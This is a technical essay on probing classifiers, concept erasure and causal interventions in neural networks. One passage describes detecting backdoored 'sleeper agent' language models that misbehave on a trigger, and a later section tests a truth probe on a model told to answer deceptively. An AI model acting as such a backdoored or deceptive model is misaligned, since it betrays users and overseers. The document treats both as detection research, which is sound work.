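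The researcher should repeat the comparison at every layer, because deeper layers change the input more even when the weights are random. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar design to measure how much of an image each layer preserves. It scores every layer with the pretrained weights, with random weights, and with weights trained for the measurement.

A new probe trained on the last hidden layer is meant to recover weights that the network's output layer already contains, so any "new" or "forgotten" interaction strength at that layer is an error of the method.

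The two-feature example shows how large that error could be. Suppose the network's output layer has weights (1, 0), and a penalised probe on the same features has weights (0.5, 0.5):

| Interaction | Probe | Output | Shared | Forgotten | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| b | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| a and b | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total strength | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

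Completeness and redundancy are both 0.5. A researcher would conclude that the layer lacks half of the output's interactions and that half of the layer's own interactions have yet to be removed, even though the output uses exactly these features.

In a real network, the same comparison gives an error floor for each order. If the probe on the last hidden layer has a completeness of 0.8 for order-four interactions, a value of 0.75 at an earlier layer is little evidence that interactions are missing there. Extracting the output's interactions twice, from different starting values, shows how much of the floor comes from the split between AND and OR. The rest comes mostly from the probe's weights.

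The probe must receive the same input as the final linear layer. In ResNet-20, that input is the 64 features after the last pooling step. The usual classifier for BERT has a nonlinear layer between the last transformer block and the final linear layer, so a probe on that block's output would be one step too early.

The floor is probably too low for early layers. A flattened early layer of ResNet-20 has thousands of features, so a probe can fit the training labels with many more sets of weights. In the last three blocks, which all have 64 channels, a researcher could also apply the network's own output weights to the pooled features, as the logit lens does for language models. This method has no probe weights to train, but it assumes that each channel represents the same feature in all three blocks.

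## Whether the network uses what the probe finds

Even if a probe passes every check on its weights, its interactions could describe patterns that the rest of the network ignores, because the later layers had their final weights before the probe was trained. The probe's loss falls when it picks up any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not the next layer uses that pattern.

Belinkov lists this disconnect between probe and network among the limitations of probing. It does no harm for some purposes, and Barez and colleagues give the example of detecting "sleeper agents", language models that misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a detector from the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. The sets could be as simple as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" in one and "no" in the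 other. The detector recognised triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. They suggest that the two groups of activations lie so far apart that many directions separate them. A safety filter can use any of those directions, even one that doesn't affect the model's output.

Cheng and colleagues claim that layers learn interactions and later layers remove them. This is a claim about what the network does with a pattern, so detecting the pattern is not enough to support it.

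### Early tests

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) tested whether a recurrent language model uses what a probe finds by changing the model's activations. The model had to choose the right form of a verb, as in "the key to the cabinets is", where the nearest noun has the wrong number. A probe predicted the number of the subject from the hidden activations. Partway through a sentence, they moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's loss, then let the model continue. Accuracy on the verbs rose from about 78% to 85% for ordinary sentences, and from about 71% to 76% for grammatical but meaningless sentences. So the probe had found a direction that affects the verb. The result is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on that direction, because changing the activations along a direction can have an effect even if they rarely vary along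 it.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They built control training sets in which a property such as verb tense had the same value in every example, so knowing it could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the property from the trained networks, largely because the pretrained word vectors already contained it. In synthetic tasks, probes recovered properties well above chance even when the properties were distributed as random noise.

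Cheng and colleagues' probes predict a label that the network needs. But control datasets show that features can retain patterns the task doesn't require, and a probe can use those patterns to predict the label.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties from BERT's features and measured how well BERT could still predict words. With all words visible in the input, it originally got about 94% right. These are two of their results:

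| Property | Probe accuracy | Majority baseline | Words right after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92% | 32% | 62% | 90% |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85% | 59% | 94% | 94% |

A probe could recover both properties, but only removing part-of-speech information hurt the predictions. Across all the properties tested, a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing that property would affect the predictions.

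### How erasure works and how it fails

Elazar and colleagues used a method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the part of the features that lies along the probe's weights, so that its score is the same for every input.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing.

One round of removal is rarely enough. Suppose one feature, $f_1$, equals a review's sentiment plus noise, and another, $f_2$, equals half of $f_1$ plus noise of its own. The best probe gives all its weight to $f_1$, because $f_2$ adds no information about the sentiment beyond what $f_1$ gives. After $f_1$ is removed, a new probe can still beat chance by using $f_2$. To remove parts of speech, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 264 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Deleting that much of a layer could do damage whatever information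 it contains, so their comparison with random directions matters.

*LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) replaces the repetition with a formula. It relies on a proof that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average features. For two classes, let $\delta$ be the difference between their averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the features. The erased features are then

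$$\tilde{h} = h - \delta \, \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

The fraction measures how far $h$ lies towards one of the classes, and the formula moves $h$ back along $\delta$ by that amount. In the example with the noisy copy, it sets $f_1$ to its average and subtracts from $f_2$ half of $f_1$'s original deviation from that average. This single step removes one dimension and leaves only the noise of $f_2$.

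LEACE removes only what a linear classifier can use. In the earlier XOR example, the features have the same average for both labels, so LEACE would change nothing and the next layer could still compute the label.

Abhinav Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) raised a more basic objection in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They argue that a probe is likely to use features other than the concept's own, even when the concept's features would be enough for perfect accuracy, in which case erasure removes the wrong features.

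Two features are enough to see how this can happen. Let $a$ represent the concept to erase and $b$ something else that the network needs. Suppose both equal 1 in every positive training example and −1 in every negative one. A probe could use $a$ alone, but using both gives a wider margin between the classes, so a maximum-margin probe weights them equally. Removing its direction turns $(a, b)$ into

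$$\left(\frac{a-b}{2},\; \frac{b-a}{2}\right)$$

If $a$ and $b$ agree, the result is (0, 0), so the erasure removes $b$ along with the concept. If a new sentence has $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, the result is (1, −1), so the erasure changes nothing. LEACE would fail in the same way, because these training examples do not distinguish $a$ from $b$.

Canby and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable Are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured the completeness and selectivity of interventions. An intervention is complete if it fully changes the target property in the features, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. Their reliability score is the harmonic mean of the two, so an intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 scores 0.45. Every method they tested showed a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity, and nonlinear interventions were almost always more reliable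 than linear ones. More complete interventions also had more effect on the model's behaviour. An erasure may therefore have no effect on the output because it was too weak, or a large effect because it removed other properties.

### Arithmetic and truth probes

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested whether features could be decoded from a model and whether the model used those same features. They gave two-digit addition and multiplication problems to three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and looked for 108 quantities, such as digits and carries, in five layers of each model. A linear method could detect the quantity in 89% of the combinations of model, layer and quantity.

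They then took the features at the equals sign just before the answer and replaced the part that the probe uses with its average. Across 1,330 cases, this lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points. Removing only the few directions in which the quantity formed a geometric shape, such as a helix, lowered accuracy by 7.7 points. In about 42% of cases, this second intervention changed the correct answer's score by at least 0.5 logits more than removing random directions did.

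Only 46 of the 1,330 cases met all four of the paper's criteria. This is not an estimate of how many quantities the models use, because two of the criteria concern the geometric shape and whether it belongs to the quantity itself or to a related one.

Related quantities can be hard to erase separately, though. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit can succeed by detecting the 21. Kumar and colleagues found that, on average, 78% to 91% of pairs of quantities had directions more closely aligned than chance would produce, depending on the model and task, so erasing one would usually remove part of another.

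In the earliest layer tested, erasing the main quantities changed accuracy by no more than two points on average, in every combination of model and task. The models may still have used those quantities in early layers, because the intervention affected only the equals sign, and the information could have reached that token later from the digits. A researcher who tests a probe on BERT's special token has the same problem and should also intervene on the other tokens.

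Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a single probe, the truth direction from *Truth is universal*. They applied it to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they had told to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, but in one test the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements. The reported accuracy implies that these included most of the true statements and most of the false ones.

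To find out which parts of the direction mattered, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a layer's features as a sum of a few directions from a large collection, here 16,384. (They also call these directions features, but here they are called components to distinguish them from the layer's own features.) They ranked the components once by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the gap between the model's "True" and "False" scores was to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 components, compared with 0.6 expected by chance, so the overlap was real but small.

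Next they subtracted sets of components from the features and counted how many answers flipped. The headline result is 27% for components on both lists, 6% for components that only the probe ranked highly, and 1% for random ones. The 27% comes from removing 54 shared components, however. With 16 components in every set, the gap is narrower:

| Components removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
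|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity of the output | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

When Tiwari and colleagues chose the components on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the shared ones still flipped more answers than the probe-only ones, but the difference was modest (12.2% against 8.5%). Tiwari and colleagues also emphasise that nearly all flips went from "True" to "False" (86 of 90 in one test). This is partly because the model rarely answered "False" to begin with. The flips changed 12% of the original "True" answers and 4% of the original "False" answers.

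Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction affects the output. The size of the probe's weights is not a good guide to which components produce this effect. Removing the components that contributed most to the probe's score flipped almost as many answers. A component's contribution depends on both its alignment with the probe and how strongly it was active.

This is mildly encouraging for interactions. An interaction at a hidden layer is the product of the probe's weights and the features' response to a group of words, so it depends on the activations as well as the probe. But removing the direction of a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 still left 82% of the answers unchanged, and these results come from one layer of one model.

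The experiment also shows why the tools need checking. When Tiwari and colleagues tried the method on a probe for cheating in computer code, the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's score. Removing components changed the probe's predictions on the autoencoder's approximation but hardly changed them on the real features. Tiwari and colleagues also avoided logistic regression, the kind of probe that Cheng and colleagues train, because its most important components depended on the penalty. With a strong penalty, the top 30 components barely overlapped with those of the unpenalised probe (IoU 0.07), although both probes had at least 98% training accuracy.

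### Tracing probes and outputs separately

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which internal components raise a probe's score and which raise the score of the next word that the model predicts. The components come from transcoders, networks that imitate a part of each layer with sparse directions. The experiment then removes the components that appear in only one of the two traces, or those that appear in both. It used 50 prompts per concept. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B:

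| Concept | Probe accuracy | Next word changed, probe-only removed | Output-only removed | Shared removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 90.9% | 0% | 100% | 78% |
| Reasoning | 76.5% | 0% | 100% | 58% |
| Sentiment | 63.0% | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Truthfulness | 55.2% | 0% | 100% | 17% |

The first two columns of changes appear to show a clean separation between what a model represents and what it outputs. The toxicity results support this best, since removing about 244 probe-only components lowered the probe's average score from 0.43 to −0.10 without changing any predicted words.

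The results for the other concepts are less convincing. The truthfulness probe was barely better than guessing, and removing its 11 or so components did not change its score. For sentiment, the paper says the removal shrank the probe's score, but the score went from −0.47 to 2.40, which is about five times as large in magnitude and has the opposite sign. In the larger model, Gemma-2-2B, removing the probe-only components for truthfulness changed 25% of the predicted words.

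The paper does not report removing random components, and the output-only sets contain about 200 to 370 components selected for their influence on the predicted word, so some of the 100% may be general damage. The next word is also a poor test of whether a model uses toxicity or sentiment, since many sentences continue the same way whether they are toxic or not. A model might use the same components if asked to judge the text.

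A sentiment classifier avoids this last problem, because its output is the label that the probe predicts. The column for shared components is more relevant here. Removing components that both the probe and the output depend on often changes the output, so the network can use some of what a probe finds without using all of it.

### What a "forgotten" interaction could be

An interaction counts as forgotten if it appears in a probe's score at a hidden layer but not in the network's output. The later layers may have discarded it, or it may lie along a direction they never used, in which case only the probe used it.

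Consider a network with residual connections, which carry each layer's features forward unless a later block changes them. At some layer it has two features. One, $u$, contains the patterns that end up in the output. The other, $r$, is 1 if the words $a$ and $b$ are both present and 0 otherwise. The combination happens to correlate with the label in the training data, so the probe uses it. The later layers could treat $r$ in at least three ways:

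| What the later layers do with r | Output | Output if a researcher erases r |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | u | u |
| Cancel it by adding −r | u + r − r = u | u |
| Combine it with a third word, c | u + r·c | u |

If $u$ contains no interaction between $a$ and $b$, the output contains none in any of the three cases, and the measures of Cheng and colleagues would classify the pair as forgotten. But in the last case the network uses the pair to build the interaction of $a$, $b$ and $c$, which the measures would count as new, so it would be a mistake to call the pair "redundant".

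In their appendix on Belinkov's survey, Cheng and colleagues say that the disconnect is central to their research. They write that their findings show that networks learn many redundant features in the middle layers and forget them later, and that their method measures this change.

The reply is partly convincing. The researchers count an interaction as shared only if the output has it too, so they do not assume that everything a probe finds reaches the output. Studies that report only a probe's accuracy lack this comparison.

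But the reply assumes what it needs to establish. Cheng and colleagues attribute differences between the probe's interactions and the output's to changes in the network's later layers, but the probe may instead have used something that the network never did. Interactions that the probe and the output share raise a similar doubt, because the probe may detect "not good" in one direction while the network uses a noisy copy in another.

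The fall in redundancy towards the output is also inconclusive. Redundancy falls if later layers cancel $r$, because probes on those layers can no longer use it. But deeper layers also offer better features for predicting the label, so a new probe may give $r$ less weight even though it is still there. A researcher can tell these cases apart without an intervention by using the vector $I_f(S)$ from the linearity equation to measure how strongly each layer's features respond to the pair. If the vector keeps its length along the direction of $r$ while the probe's interaction shrinks, $r$ is still present and the probes are giving it less weight.

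### Erasing one interaction

The most direct test is to erase the probe's direction and recalculate the output's interactions. For a two-label probe, let $\hat{w}$ be its weight vector scaled to length 1. The researcher replaces the features $h$ of every masked version with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \hat{w}\,\big(\hat{w} \cdot (h - \mu)\big)$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed average, and runs the remaining layers on the result. The probe now gives every version the same score, so all its interactions are zero. If the output's interactions stay as they were, the later layers did not need this direction. A ten-label probe requires the removal of up to nine directions, because its probabilities depend on the differences between ten sets of weights.

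Erasing the whole direction is too blunt to test one forgotten interaction, since the output may change because of the shared interactions that lie along the same direction. The formulas for interactions allow a more precise test. Universal matching holds for each feature separately, so a researcher can subtract the contribution of a single group $S$:

$$\tilde{f}(x_T) = \begin{cases} f(x_T) - \hat{w}\,\big(\hat{w} \cdot I_f(S)\big) & \text{if } T \text{ contains } S \\ f(x_T) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

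This sets the probe's plain AND interaction for $S$ to zero and leaves all its other interactions unchanged.

In the earlier example of "not good", the probe's log-odds of "negative" were 2.2 for the whole phrase, and the interaction between the two words was 4.0. The researcher would shift the features of the whole phrase until the log-odds fell to −1.8, their value without the interaction, and leave the other three versions unchanged. The later layers then process the shifted features. If the interaction in the network's output falls towards zero, those layers depend on the negation in the direction the probe found. If it barely changes, they either get the negation from another direction or compute it later from the separate words.

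To see whether another direction is involved, the researcher can subtract the whole vector $I_f(S)$ instead of only the part along the probe's weights:

| Output after removing the part along the probe | Output after removing the whole vector | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | Later layers use what the probe found |
| Stays the same | Changes | Later layers use the combination, but from another direction |
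| Stays the same | Stays the same | Later layers ignore the combination or cancel it |

The test alters only the versions of the input that contain all of $S$, so a change can appear only in $S$ itself or in larger groups that contain it. For a forgotten interaction, any change would most likely appear in the larger groups, as with $a$, $b$ and $c$. For a pair in a ten-word sentence, the researcher needs to rerun 256 of the 1,024 versions, and only from layer $l$ onwards.

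The last row of the table doesn't show whether the later layers ignore the combination or cancel it. In a network with residual connections, the researcher can test this by comparing what each later block adds to the features before and after the combination is removed. If the blocks add the same as before, they ignored the combination. If a block added $-r$ before the removal but not after, it was cancelling the combination. Only in this second case have later layers removed the interaction in the sense that Cheng and colleagues describe.

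Any such test needs a comparison with other directions. A random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions would usually contain very little of a given interaction, so removing it would change the features much less. A fairer control shifts the features by the same distance in a random direction, or along the weights of a probe trained on shuffled labels. The shifted features may also be unlike any that the network normally produces. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention can work through unintended pathways, which would make the output change even if the network normally ignores the direction. Repeating the test with shifts of a quarter and half the size would help show whether the output's interactions change gradually.

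Cheng and colleagues report no interventions on hidden layers. Their ResNet-20 would be a good network to try first, because its later layers appeared to drop mainly high-order interactions and each of its blocks adds separately to the features. The researcher could take the strongest forgotten interactions from a middle layer, remove them one at a time, and count how many fall into each row of the table.
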